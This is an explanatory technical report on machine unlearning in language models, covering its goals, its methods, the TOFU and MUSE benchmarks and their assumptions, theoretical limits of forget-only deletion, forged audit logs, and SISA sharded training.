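# Machine Unlearning in Deployed Models: What Realistic Tests Assume and Show

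## What unlearning promises and what its tests assume

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses the influence of some of its training data, stops producing certain content, or loses a dangerous ability, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model gives high probability to the text in a vast collection, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each document affects many weights, which other documents also affect, so a developer cannot find a person's record in the model and delete it. The sure way to remove its influence is to delete the record from the collection and retrain the model from scratch, but for a large model this is too slow and expensive to do on request. Unlearning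 methods aim for the same result, or one the requester would accept instead, at a small fraction of the cost.

People describe various requests as making a model forget, but the right result depends on the request. A patient may want a company to delete her medical record from a model, a music publisher may want a chatbot to stop reproducing a song's lyrics, and a developer's safety staff may want a model to lose knowledge useful for making a biological weapon.

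The patient is asking for data deletion, meaning she wants the model the company would have had if it had never trained on her record. If that model could still describe the usual treatment for her illness because thousands of other records do, the deletion has not failed.

The publisher is asking for output suppression, and cares about what comes out of the chatbot. It makes little difference to the publisher which of the many web pages with the lyrics taught them to the model, or whether the weights still encode them somewhere. (A filter that catches the song on its way to the user may serve as well. It leaves the weights alone, so it is a rival to unlearning and not a form of it.)

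The safety staff are asking for capability removal. They want to remove an ability that the model may have learned by combining material from many harmless textbooks and papers, and nobody can give them a list of the documents responsible.

Achieving one of these aims does not ensure another. A company could retrain without the publisher's copy of the song, and the new model might still reproduce it from copies on fan sites. The company could also train a model to refuse every question about the patient while her record still affects the weights. Some researchers would therefore reserve "unlearning" for data deletion, but the term commonly covers all three aims, and this report uses it that way.

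### Exact and approximate deletion

Data deletion has the most precise definition, and the best-known tests draw on it. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part of D whose influence must be removed. The rest of D is the retain set, R. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on R alone. An unlearning method takes F and the model trained on D, and returns a new model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call the unlearning exact if, for every D and F, the new model has the same probability distribution as the retrained reference.

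The definition uses a distribution because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. The definition therefore requires unlearning to produce any given model with the same probability as retraining, rather than to reproduce one particular retrained model.

Hardly any method for large models can meet that standard, so researchers relax it. One popular version uses two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any set S of possible models, it requires that

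P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. S could be, for instance, all the models that complete the patient's record correctly from its first line. Suppose that a fifth of retrained models would manage this by luck, that ε is 0.1 and that δ is zero. Then the share of unlearned models that manage it must lie between about 18 and 22 per cent. A smaller ε narrows the band, and δ is a small allowance for events that break the ratio. With both at zero the definition is exact again. The form comes from differential privacy, a body of technique that limits how far any single record can affect a published result. Yoon and colleagues stress that other measures of distance are just as legitimate, including measures of how the models behave and not of their weights, so long as the comparison is with retraining on R.

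Unlearning research began with deleting data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to demand that organisations erase their personal data, but a model can carry traces of a record after the company has dropped it from the database. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) traces the research back to Cao and Yang (2015), who replaced the training data with sums so that a developer could subtract one person's contribution. Bourtoule and colleagues later proposed SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and pools their answers, so that a deletion means retraining the model for only one shard. This is exact, but it helps only developers who set up training that way from the start, and many services did not. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers and tried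 to remove a handful of labelled pictures or a whole class.

### How the methods change a model

For a language model already in service, the usual tool is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general recipe as the sum of two losses, a loss being a quantity that training drives down:

forget loss, averaged over F + λ × retain loss, averaged over R

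Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer y after a question x. The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss, −log p, which is small when the model predicts the retained text well. The number λ sets the weight of the retain loss, and at λ = 0 the method uses no retained data. Methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Training lowered −log p on the forget examples, so gradient ascent raises it again, which amounts to minimising

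log p, averaged over F

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the examples to be forgotten, in the hope of undoing the training that lowered it. On its own this tends to wreck the model, a failure that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse and explain in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The method minimizes log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer, and log p has no lower bound as p approaches zero. An example that the model can no longer answer therefore keeps changing the weights about as much as before. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero, the forgetting score improved briefly and then fell as well, and the answers turned to gibberish.

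Gradient ascent uses retained data only if the developer adds them. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to do this in *TOFU*. The first, gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on retained examples. The second adds a penalty when the model's predictions on retained text drift from those it made before unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is negative preference optimisation, or NPO. It derives from a method for teaching models human preferences, which trains on pairs of answers where people liked one better than the other. NPO throws away the preferred answer and treats every forget-set answer as a rejected one. It minimises

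(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over F

where p₀ is the probability that the original model, before any unlearning, gave to the same answer, and β is a setting. (Papers on NPO call this original model the "reference model". It has nothing to do with the retrained reference: it is the model that still contains F.)

The formula implies that the loss cannot go below zero, and that each example's gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2r/(1 + r), where r is (p/p₀)^β. At the start p equals p₀, so r and the weight are both 1 and NPO begins as gradient ascent. Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and the answer is forty tokens long. Once each token has become about three times less likely, the probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰. Then r is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.02, so the example has almost no further effect on the model. For a simple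 classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the model's original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but much more slowly under NPO, with the logarithm of that number.

The NPO formula contains only forget examples, but the best results came with a retain loss added. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its general ability and, more surprisingly, its forgetting score rose too. From 2 to 5, the forgetting score fell again. They guess that retained examples preserve the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model responds as a retrained one would, with sensible answers that contain the wrong facts. If they are right, a developer with no retained data gets both weaker forgetting and a less capable model.

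SimNPO removes NPO's comparison with the original model. Fan and colleagues argue that this comparison misdirects effort because the original model had memorised some forget examples strongly and others barely at all, yet NPO is designed to push the probability of every answer well below its starting value, even when that value was already low. They say it therefore does too little to remove the strongly memorised examples. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the SimNPO loss in terms of the average log-probability per token.

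 Rearranged to match the NPO formula above, it is

(2/β) × log(1 + e^γ × q^β), averaged over F

where q is the typical probability of a token in the answer (the geometric mean) and γ is a margin that the developer sets. Using q in place of p stops long answers from counting as nearly forgotten merely because they are long. The loss again contains forget examples only, though a developer can add a retain loss, as with NPO. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods on ten measures and ranked SimNPO first, with a warning about the limits of their ranking procedure.

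Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its activations, and hands them to the next. RMU alters the weights of a few neighbouring layers so as to minimise

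‖h − c·u‖², averaged over forget text + α × ‖h − h₀‖², averaged over retained text

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is what the original model produced there, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are settings. On forget text, the activations move towards something meaningless, so the later layers receive little usable information. On retained text, they stay near their original values. The method itself therefore uses retained data, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists a forget dataset and a retain dataset as its two inputs. Both datasets can be plain documents instead of questions and answers, which suits capability removal, where a developer has papers about a field but no list of the sentences from which the model learned it.

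*UNDIAL* (2024) gives the model a definite target. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position in the forget text, UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, then trains the model to reproduce the adjusted predictions. If the token had a probability of 90 per cent and γ is 5, the target is about 6 per cent, and the other tokens share the difference in their old proportions. Training can settle once the model reaches this target, whereas gradient ascent has no target at which to stop. The loss needs no retained data because the model's own predictions for the other tokens constrain the training. However, they do so only at positions in the forget text, and the loss has no term for the model's answers elsewhere.

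### The design of TOFU and MUSE

To test whether unlearning works, researchers need to know what a model learned and from where. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, does this with made-up people. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. They assigned each author details such as a birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, because in an early trial without these details, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their books were full of "echoes" and "whispers". Since the authors don't exist, no model can have been trained on facts about them before the experiment. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is the maximum.

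The unlearning task is to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, or 2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 questions between them. The remaining authors form the retain set. The researchers create the retrained reference by fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set only. This takes one short round of fine-tuning because the base model contained no information about the authors.

TOFU's forget-quality score compares the unlearned model with this reference in three steps.

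1. For each forget question, compute the truth ratio: the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability that it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. One invented author writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer has her writing romance in an otherwise similar sentence. A model that has learned the fact will tend to have a low ratio.
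2. Collect the ratios for all the forget questions, once from the unlearned model and once from the reference.
3. Apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and turns it into a p-value. That p-value is the score.

A high score means only that the test found no clear difference, though Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The test can miss a difference when it has too little data. On TOFU's 1 per cent split, which has 40 questions, the largest gap must exceed about 0.30 for the p-value to fall below 0.05, by the usual approximation. On the 10 per cent split, which has 400, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same leftover trace could therefore pass on the smaller split and fail on the larger one. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so too much forgetting on some questions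 can offset too little on others.

Besides forget quality, TOFU measures model utility, which combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very bad result lowers the whole score sharply. The methods that Maini and colleagues first tried all did badly. On Llama-2-7B with 1 per cent to forget, no forget-quality score exceeded 0.01, and on the larger splits the models that scored well on forgetting had become unusable. NPO later did better. On the 5 per cent split, only its variants passed 0.05 in forget quality, and on the 10 per cent split, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. TOFU is widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models.

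*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented facts. Its News corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. Its Books corpus uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. The researchers reasoned that a model should lose the novels but keep general knowledge about them. For each corpus, they started with a base model of about seven billion weights that had not been trained on the text. They fine-tuned it on the forget and retain sets together to make the model for unlearning, and on the retain set alone to make the reference model. *MUSE* scores six criteria, of which the first three concern the data's owner and the last three the company that runs the model.

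1. No verbatim memorisation. Give the model the opening of a forget-set passage and measure how far its continuation overlaps with the real one.
2. No knowledge memorisation. Put questions about the content of the forget set and measure the overlap with the correct answers.
3. No privacy leakage. Nobody should be able to tell that the forget set was ever in the training data.
4. Utility preservation. Put questions about the content of the retain set.
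5. Scalability. Repeat with larger forget sets, from 0.8 million tokens up to 3.3 million.
6. Sustainability. Apply several unlearning requests one after another, four in this case.

The privacy criterion uses a membership-inference attack, which guesses whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. Lee and colleagues measure how well the attack separates the forget set from held-out articles of the same kind, and compare the result with that for the retrained reference. A method can fail by removing too little, so that the model still predicts the forget set as if it had trained on it. It can also fail by removing too much, so that the model assigns the text such an abnormally low probability that it stands out. NPO with a retain loss failed on News by removing too much.

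MUSE also shows why forgetting scores mean little unless they are compared with a reference model's. On News, the retrained model, which had never trained on the forget articles, scored 20.8 on verbatim memorisation and 33.1 on knowledge, because a fluent model shares words and facts with any news story. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO scored zero on both measures because they had destroyed the model, as their zero scores on the retained articles show. Their scores on the forget articles alone could be mistaken for perfect forgetting.

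### Who supplies the data

TOFU and MUSE provide nearly everything an unlearning method could use. Two other widely used benchmarks provide less. WMDP, by Li and colleagues, measures whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, and RWKU measures whether it has lost knowledge of a famous person. Both start from an ordinary model as its developer released it.

| Benchmark | Who supplies the forget data | Who supplies the retained data | Retrained reference |
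|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | The benchmark: every question about the chosen authors | The benchmark: every question about the other authors | Yes, by fine-tuning on the retained authors only |
| MUSE | The benchmark: news articles, or the Harry Potter novels | The benchmark: other news articles, or fan-wiki pages | Yes, by fine-tuning on the retained text only |
| WMDP | The benchmark, but as a stand-in: papers and code on the dangerous subject | The experimenter, who picks general text as a substitute | No |
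| RWKU | Nobody: the method gets a name | Nobody | No |

Dorna and colleagues class WMDP among the tasks with no defined forget corpus, while *TULIP* (2026) uses the forget corpora released with the benchmark, which contain papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for biosecurity and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity. Both descriptions are accurate because the corpora exist but are only samples of each subject, and nobody claims that a given model learned the subject from those documents.

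Experiments often use only part of the retain set, even when the benchmark supplies all of it. Maini and colleagues sampled no more retained examples than forget examples in each pass, so that the computation would scale with the size of the request. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 400 retained questions for every TOFU split, although each split leaves between 3,600 and 3,960 questions to retain.

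### Six assumptions

A developer who expects a good score on TOFU or MUSE to hold for a real unlearning request makes six assumptions.

1. The forget set is known and complete. Every method above starts from F, and none of them finds it. Maini and colleagues say plainly that a real request poses two problems, finding the forget set and then unlearning it, and that TOFU addresses only the unlearning. Finding it can be hard even to define. As Yoon and colleagues point out, "forget Stephen King" might refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions.

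2. The original data are at hand. Cadet and colleagues call it a "critical assumption" of their image benchmark that the method has the original model, the forget set, the retain set and a validation set. A company that has deleted its training data, or that adapts a model somebody else trained, may have only the model. Maini and colleagues expect that finding a suitable retain set will be a challenge of its own in practice.

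3. A retrained reference exists. Forget quality and MUSE's privacy score are both comparisons with one, and without it neither can be computed. The benchmarks get theirs cheaply because the forget set entered the model in a short fine-tuning run. If the data went in during the main training, building the reference means repeating that training, and a developer who could afford to do so could release the retrained model and skip unlearning altogether.

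4. Forget and retain content are separable. An invented author's birthplace has no bearing on anyone else's. Even so, when Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to the 5 per cent split, performance fell most on the retained invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. Damage followed closeness to the forgotten material. Knowledge of how a virus spreads serves vaccine research as well as weapons, and there the two sets may have no clean boundary between them.

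5. Test questions are fixed and cooperative. TOFU uses a set list of plainly worded questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, observe that standard evaluations rely on clean questions of this sort, and so do not test whether someone could get the information back by rephrasing, playing a role or otherwise working around the model's training. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will try more than one wording.

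6. There is one request, and the model never changes afterwards. Requests under data-protection law arrive at different times and each has a deadline, so a company cannot save them up for one large run. When Lee and colleagues applied four requests in sequence, the model's utility tended to fall with each. They did not report whether the content of the early requests came back during the later ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) checks for that by computing forget quality over all the requests together after the last one. Developers also go on to fine-tune, compress and update the models they release, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same.

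## Theory: what can be guaranteed without the full data

When a developer lacks some of the data that TOFU and MUSE supply, an unlearning method may fail because it is a poor method or because no method could succeed. Theory can distinguish these cases, but only with a definition of success. Two papers from 2026 try to provide one. They make nearly the same distinction but use the word "unlearning" for opposite sides of it.

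Yoon and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion and want other names, such as suppression or editing, for everything else. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) instead call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a behaviour or concept of which the forget set is only a sample. They reason that training fits a model to particular examples, while learning carries over to new ones, so the names for the reverse processes should reflect that difference.

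Suppose that 300 documents in a model's training data describe how to make a nerve agent, and that the developer has found 30 of them. Data deletion, or "untraining", aims for the model that training without those 30 would have produced. That model would still be trained on the other 270 and may well explain the synthesis. Triantafillou and colleagues' "unlearning" aims for a model trained on none of the 300, although the method is given only the 30. If D is the training data, B is the set of all examples in D that show the behaviour, and the forget set F is part of B, then untraining should match retraining on D without F, and unlearning should match retraining on D without B. The two goals coincide when the developer has found every example.

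Yoon and colleagues would therefore apply the word "unlearning" to deleting a patient's record but not to removing weapons knowledge, and Triantafillou and colleagues would do the opposite. Both groups want researchers to name their goal and test against a reference that fits it. They differ on whether such a reference exists for a behaviour. Yoon and colleagues treat the boundary of "weapons knowledge" as a policy choice that no dataset settles. Triantafillou and colleagues define it through B, but concede that in practice nobody may be able to list B. They also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because a model could learn these from almost any data.

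The choice of goal can decide whether a method should change the model at all. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, due to Feldman (2020), for a single training example:

memorisation = P(correct on the example, after training with it) − P(correct on the example, after training without it)

If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model will give that label only if it has trained on the photograph, so the score is near 1. The score is near 0 for a correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat, because the model learns the same thing from other cat photographs. If a forget set contains only photographs like this, and training without them would not change other predictions either, the correct way to delete them is to leave the model unchanged. If the goal were to remove the concept "cat", the same forget set would require a large change to the model.

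A test that suits one goal can therefore mislead about the other. If a membership-inference attack cannot detect that the 30 nerve-agent documents were in the training data, that is evidence of successful deletion, but it is little evidence of whether the model can still help make the agent.

### Abilities that come from the forget set

Data deletion can also reach well beyond the forget set. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning traces (worked solutions) from another firm's model. Several providers forbid this in their terms. The company's model gets better at mathematics in general, and the other firm later demands that the company remove the traces.

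If the test of success uses only the problems in the traces, the company can pass by making its model refuse those problems or answer them with nonsense, and the model would still keep its improvement on all other problems. Yoon and colleagues call such an improvement a derived capability, meaning an ability that plausibly came from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. They would test for it with new mathematical problems and compare the score with that of the retrained reference.

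Suppose the model solves 70 per cent of new problems and would have solved 50 per cent had it never trained on the traces. An unlearned model that still solves 70 per cent retains the traces' influence, while one that solves only 30 per cent has lost too much, including ability that came from data the company was entitled to. Yoon and colleagues admit that faithful deletion is often uncomfortable, because it may remove an ability that the company and its users value. In their view, a method designed to preserve that ability may be useful, but it does not delete the data.

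In this example, the right score depends on what other mathematics the company trained on. The traces do not contain that information, so a method that receives only the model and the traces would have to find it in the model.

### When the model and the forget set are not enough

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that for some learners the information needed for forget-only unlearning is gone. In their setting, the method receives the trained model and the forget set, but no retained data, training logs, saved intermediate models or summary statistics unless the model itself contains them. The guarantee must hold for every dataset and every request up to a given size.

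A very simple learner shows the problem. Its examples are numbers labelled "negative" or "positive", with every negative smaller than every positive, and it stores the largest negative as the threshold between them. (Radić and colleagues use the mirror image, a learner that stores the smallest positive.) Whether the negatives are {2, 7, 9} or {2, 3, 9}, it stores 9. If somebody asks to delete the 9, retraining gives 7 in the first case and 3 in the second. A forget-only method has the same information in both cases, the stored 9 and the request to delete it, so it must treat them alike. If it answers 5, it is off by 2 in both, and any other single answer is off by more than 2 in one of them.

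Choosing at random does not help, because no way of randomising can bring the average error below 2 in both cases. A coin toss between 3 and 7, for example, is right half the time but still has an average error of 2 in each case.

The same argument limits how small ε, the measure of closeness to retraining, can be. Because this learner is deterministic, Radić and colleagues let the unlearning method add random noise. They compare its output with the result of running the same method on a retrained model with an empty deletion request. They also require an empty request to leave a model roughly unchanged. Otherwise, a method could match its reference perfectly by returning the same useless threshold every time.

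Suppose the noise keeps the retrained threshold within 1 of its proper value 99 per cent of the time, so between 6 and 8 for one dataset and between 2 and 4 for the other. The forget-only method gives the same distribution of answers for both datasets. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them has a probability of 50 per cent or less under that distribution. For the corresponding dataset, the method misses the range at least 50 per cent of the time, and retraining misses it at most 1 per cent. With δ at zero, e^ε must be at least the ratio of these two probabilities, which is at least 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. The ε of 0.1 in the earlier example of approximate deletion allowed a ratio of only about 1.1.

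Radić and colleagues state their theorem in terms of Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the distance between two distributions. In the limit that corresponds to the ε used here, it says that if N datasets give the same model, and retraining misses its own range with probability u, then

e^ε ≥ the larger of N × (1 − u) and (N − 1)/(N × u)

With N = 2 and u = 0.01, the second expression gives the 50 above. With a thousand colliding datasets, the first gives 990, because the method must split a total probability of 1 among a thousand separate ranges, each of which needs nearly all of it.

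The same problem arises beyond thresholds, for example in a learner that stores the median of its data. The median of {−10, −10, 0, 0, 0} is 0, and so is the median of {0, 0, 0, 10, 10}. Deleting two zeros from each changes the medians to −10 and 10, the opposite ends of the range. For one standard classifier, the hard-margin linear support vector machine, the correct models after deleting a single example can be any distance apart, so no fixed ε covers all cases. This is partly because the distance depends on the length of the vector the classifier stores as well as its direction, but even if only the direction counts, the two correct boundaries can be at right angles.

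A further result covers any learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its training data, provided that τ labelled examples are enough to single out any rule it can choose. In the construction, the forget set contains τ + 1 copies of the examples that single out one rule, and the retained data contains at most τ examples that single out another. A learner trained on everything picks the rule that fits the forget set, because that rule makes at most τ errors and any other makes at least τ + 1. The trained model is therefore the same whatever the retained examples were, but after deletion they determine which rule the learner should pick. The forget set in this construction can be τ + 1 times the size of the retained data, whereas a realistic request might come from a patient who wants one record removed among millions. The results for thresholds and support vector machines are harder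 to dismiss as unrealistic, because they require only a single deletion.

### What a learner would have to keep

A learner that stored its entire dataset inside the model could always carry out a deletion request, so forget-only deletion cannot be proved impossible for all learners. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much a model must reveal about its training data for forget-only deletion to work. They measure this by mutual information, the number of bits that someone learns about the dataset from having the model.

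A threshold learner that supports exact deletion must store much more information about its data than an ordinary one. Take 1,000 examples, one from each of 1,000 consecutive blocks of 1,024 positions. An ordinary threshold reveals the position of one example within its block, which is 10 bits. To support the exact deletion of any 100 examples, the model must store at least 1,000 bits. Keeping the 101 examples nearest the boundary would be enough, because the new threshold is always among them. In general, the requirement grows in proportion to the number of deletions allowed, and is lower if the method may sometimes give a different answer from retraining. If requests may cover half of the dataset, the bound reaches half of all the information in it.

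Unlearning may require a record of the training data even when an ordinary model reveals nothing about that data. Radić and colleagues construct data for ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line with a penalty λ on large coefficients, in which each category has equally many examples labelled +1 and −1. The labels cancel, so every fitted coefficient is zero, whether a category has one pair of examples or three. If one +1 example is deleted, retraining changes that category's coefficient to −1/(2C − 1 + λ), where C is the original number of pairs. With λ = 1, it is −1/2 for one pair, −1/4 for two and −1/6 for three. The original coefficient is zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to work out which new value is correct.

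In that case a developer needs to keep only the number of examples in each category. These counts resemble the sums in Cao and Yang's early method. The "memorization" in the paper's title may mean a few well-chosen totals. Radić and colleagues prove how much information a model must carry, but their bounds do not identify which statistics to keep or how to store them. They also note that a single threshold cannot hold the extra information, so a learner built for deletion may have to output something larger than an ordinary model.

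This is in tension with the reason for deleting data. To support any deletion request, the model has to retain information about many people who will never make one, and membership-inference and extraction attacks find memorised examples most easily. A developer could keep this information outside the model and guard it more closely, but unlearning would then no longer be forget-only.

### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

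Even if a company holds all its data and says it has retrained its model without a patient's record, the patient cannot confirm this by examining the new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, using a technique they call forging.

At each training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how each would change the model's weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose the patient's record would move a weight by 5 and the other record in its batch would move it by 1, for an average of 3. Two different records that would move it by 4 and 2 give the same average, so the weight ends up in the same place. A real model has far more weights and the match is only approximate, but a company can draw many batches at random and keep the one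 whose average comes closest to the original.

Suppose a regulator asks for a log of the training run with every saved model state and every batch. The regulator repeats each step and checks that it leads to the next saved state, allowing a small error because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware. A dishonest company can take the log of its original run, find each batch that contains the patient's record, and substitute a batch without it that gives nearly the same step. If the substitutes fall within the tolerance, the log passes even though the company has retrained nothing and the weights are unchanged. Thudi and colleagues report that this works for standard models and datasets. Such logs came from research on model theft, where a thief has only the finished model and would have to invent an entire run, but the company has a genuine run and needs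 to alter only a few steps.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same weights can count as both "unlearned" and "not unlearned", and that any definition based only on the weights is therefore wrong. One could object that the definition of exact deletion compares probabilities, while a forged log shows only that training on the retained data could have led to these weights, not that it would have done so as often as the original training did. They answer that a forger can also adjust how often each substitute batch comes up, until the forged runs have the same distribution as the genuine ones. The company would then be choosing its batches in an unusual way, but only someone who inspected the training procedure would notice.

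That supports their practical recommendation, which is that a company can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and that an outsider must be able to check that the company ran it. Their argument does not show that honest retraining fails to delete anything, or that the retrained reference is useless to a developer who wants to test its own method and has no reason to deceive itself.

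*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable". It replaces the comparison to a retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can check on a model's outputs. Together with a limit on the loss of utility, this condition implies a form of approximate deletion. The discussion of deployment covers how an outside party might verify a deployed model in practice.

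### What planning ahead buys

Radić and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should keep what it will need for unlearning, and SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) is the best-known way to do so. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed it to limit how far each example's influence can spread. The developer splits the data into S random shards, divides each shard into R slices, and trains a separate model on each shard. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on until it has trained on the full shard, and the developer saves a copy after each stage. To delete an example, the developer loads the copy saved just before the example's slice was added and repeats the training from there without the example. The S models never exchange updates, so the others have not trained on the example and don't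 need to change. The models answer a query together, for instance by majority vote.

If 100,000 examples are split into 10 shards, each with four slices of 2,500, deleting one example means retraining one model on 10,000 examples, a tenth of the work of retraining on everything. Slicing saves more work if the example is in a late slice. The four stages of training use one, two, three and four slices. Bourtoule and colleagues give each stage the same number of passes over its data, so the work per stage is in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4, or 10 units in total.

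| Slice with the deleted example | Stages to repeat | Cost in units | Speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 4 | 10 | 10 times |
| Second | 2 to 4 | 9 | 11 times |
| Third | 3 and 4 | 7 | 14 times |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 25 times |

The 25-fold speed-up matches Bourtoule and colleagues' formula for the best case, (R + 1) × S/2. If the example is equally likely to be in any slice, retraining takes 7.5 units of work on average, a speed-up of about 13 times. Adding slices raises the best-case speed-up without limit but hardly changes the average, because by the same arithmetic slicing alone never saves more than a third of the work on average, and most of the benefit comes from the shards.

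Sharding saves less when several requests are handled together. With 10 shards, ten random requests affect about 6.5 shards on average, so handling them together takes nearly two thirds of the computation of a full retraining, before any saving from slices. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, sharding stopped helping once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, they measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. The best-case speed-up for a single request with those settings is 510 times.

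Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on these two tasks. On ImageNet, a much harder task with photographs in a thousand categories, the same settings gave a speed-up of only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even though an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Each model was trained on only a twentieth of the data, and combining the weak models' votes did not recover the lost accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points. But deletion then covers only the later training, and the developer would still have to rebuild the starting model to meet a request about the earlier data.

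With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the developer must also store 1,000 models. For a language model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, these take up about 14 terabytes. The developer has to keep the training data too, because repeating a stage requires the rest of the shard. All 20 final models must process every query.

It is less clear how to combine the answers when they are not labels. Twenty classifiers can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but voting doesn't work when twenty language models each write a different paragraph. Voting also made no sense for the models in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which estimate the answers to database queries. The paper instead added up the models' separate estimates for counts and sums, and pooled their samples when the task was to generate synthetic data. Neither method would give one coherent answer to a question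 put to several language models.

Dividing the data randomly also works better for requests to remove individual records than for requests to remove a whole topic. If documents on a topic are scattered across all the shards, removing them means retraining every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues propose placing data that people are likely to withdraw where removing it requires the least retraining, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses structured subsets to keep retraining local when removing an entire class from an image classifier. Both approaches require the developer to guess before training which data people will later ask it to remove.

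A developer can also prepare by training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of every example from the start. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, such a model already satisfies the approximate definition for any one record, so the developer can honour a single request by doing nothing. The guarantee weakens as requests accumulate. In pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, a bound of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. With ε = 0.1, a hundred requests bring the bound to 10, which allows the probability of a given training outcome to differ by a factor of about 22,000 with and without those records. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because a small influence is still not zero, and a model that allowed zero influence from every example could learn nothing. That objection matters if a law or contract demands exact deletion rather than a close approximation.

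SISA also requires users to trust the provider. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider and offer users evidence only that the algorithm deletes data correctly if the provider runs it correctly. An outsider who doubts that the provider ran it correctly faces the problem that Thudi and colleagues describe.

### What the theorems leave open for language models

The forget-only bounds come from worst cases, but many deletion requests are easier. If somebody asks to delete the 2 from {2, 7, 9}, the threshold stays at 9, and a method can determine this from the stored 9 alone. It needs the remaining data only when the largest number is deleted. Many documents in a language model's training data may be like the 2, because the model learns the same things from thousands of others. But while a developer can easily check that 2 is less than 9, there is no such simple check for a document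 among billions.

Radić and colleagues accept that forget-only methods can work in practice. They attribute the successes in the literature to four kinds of favourable circumstances: the request is easy, the model is stable enough for a small local change to suffice, a substitute supplies the missing information about the retained data, or the test requires less than a match with retraining. They leave open how their bounds apply to today's large models. These models memorise a good deal of their training data, and a method might be able to use that memory for deletion, but nobody has yet shown how to do so with a guarantee.

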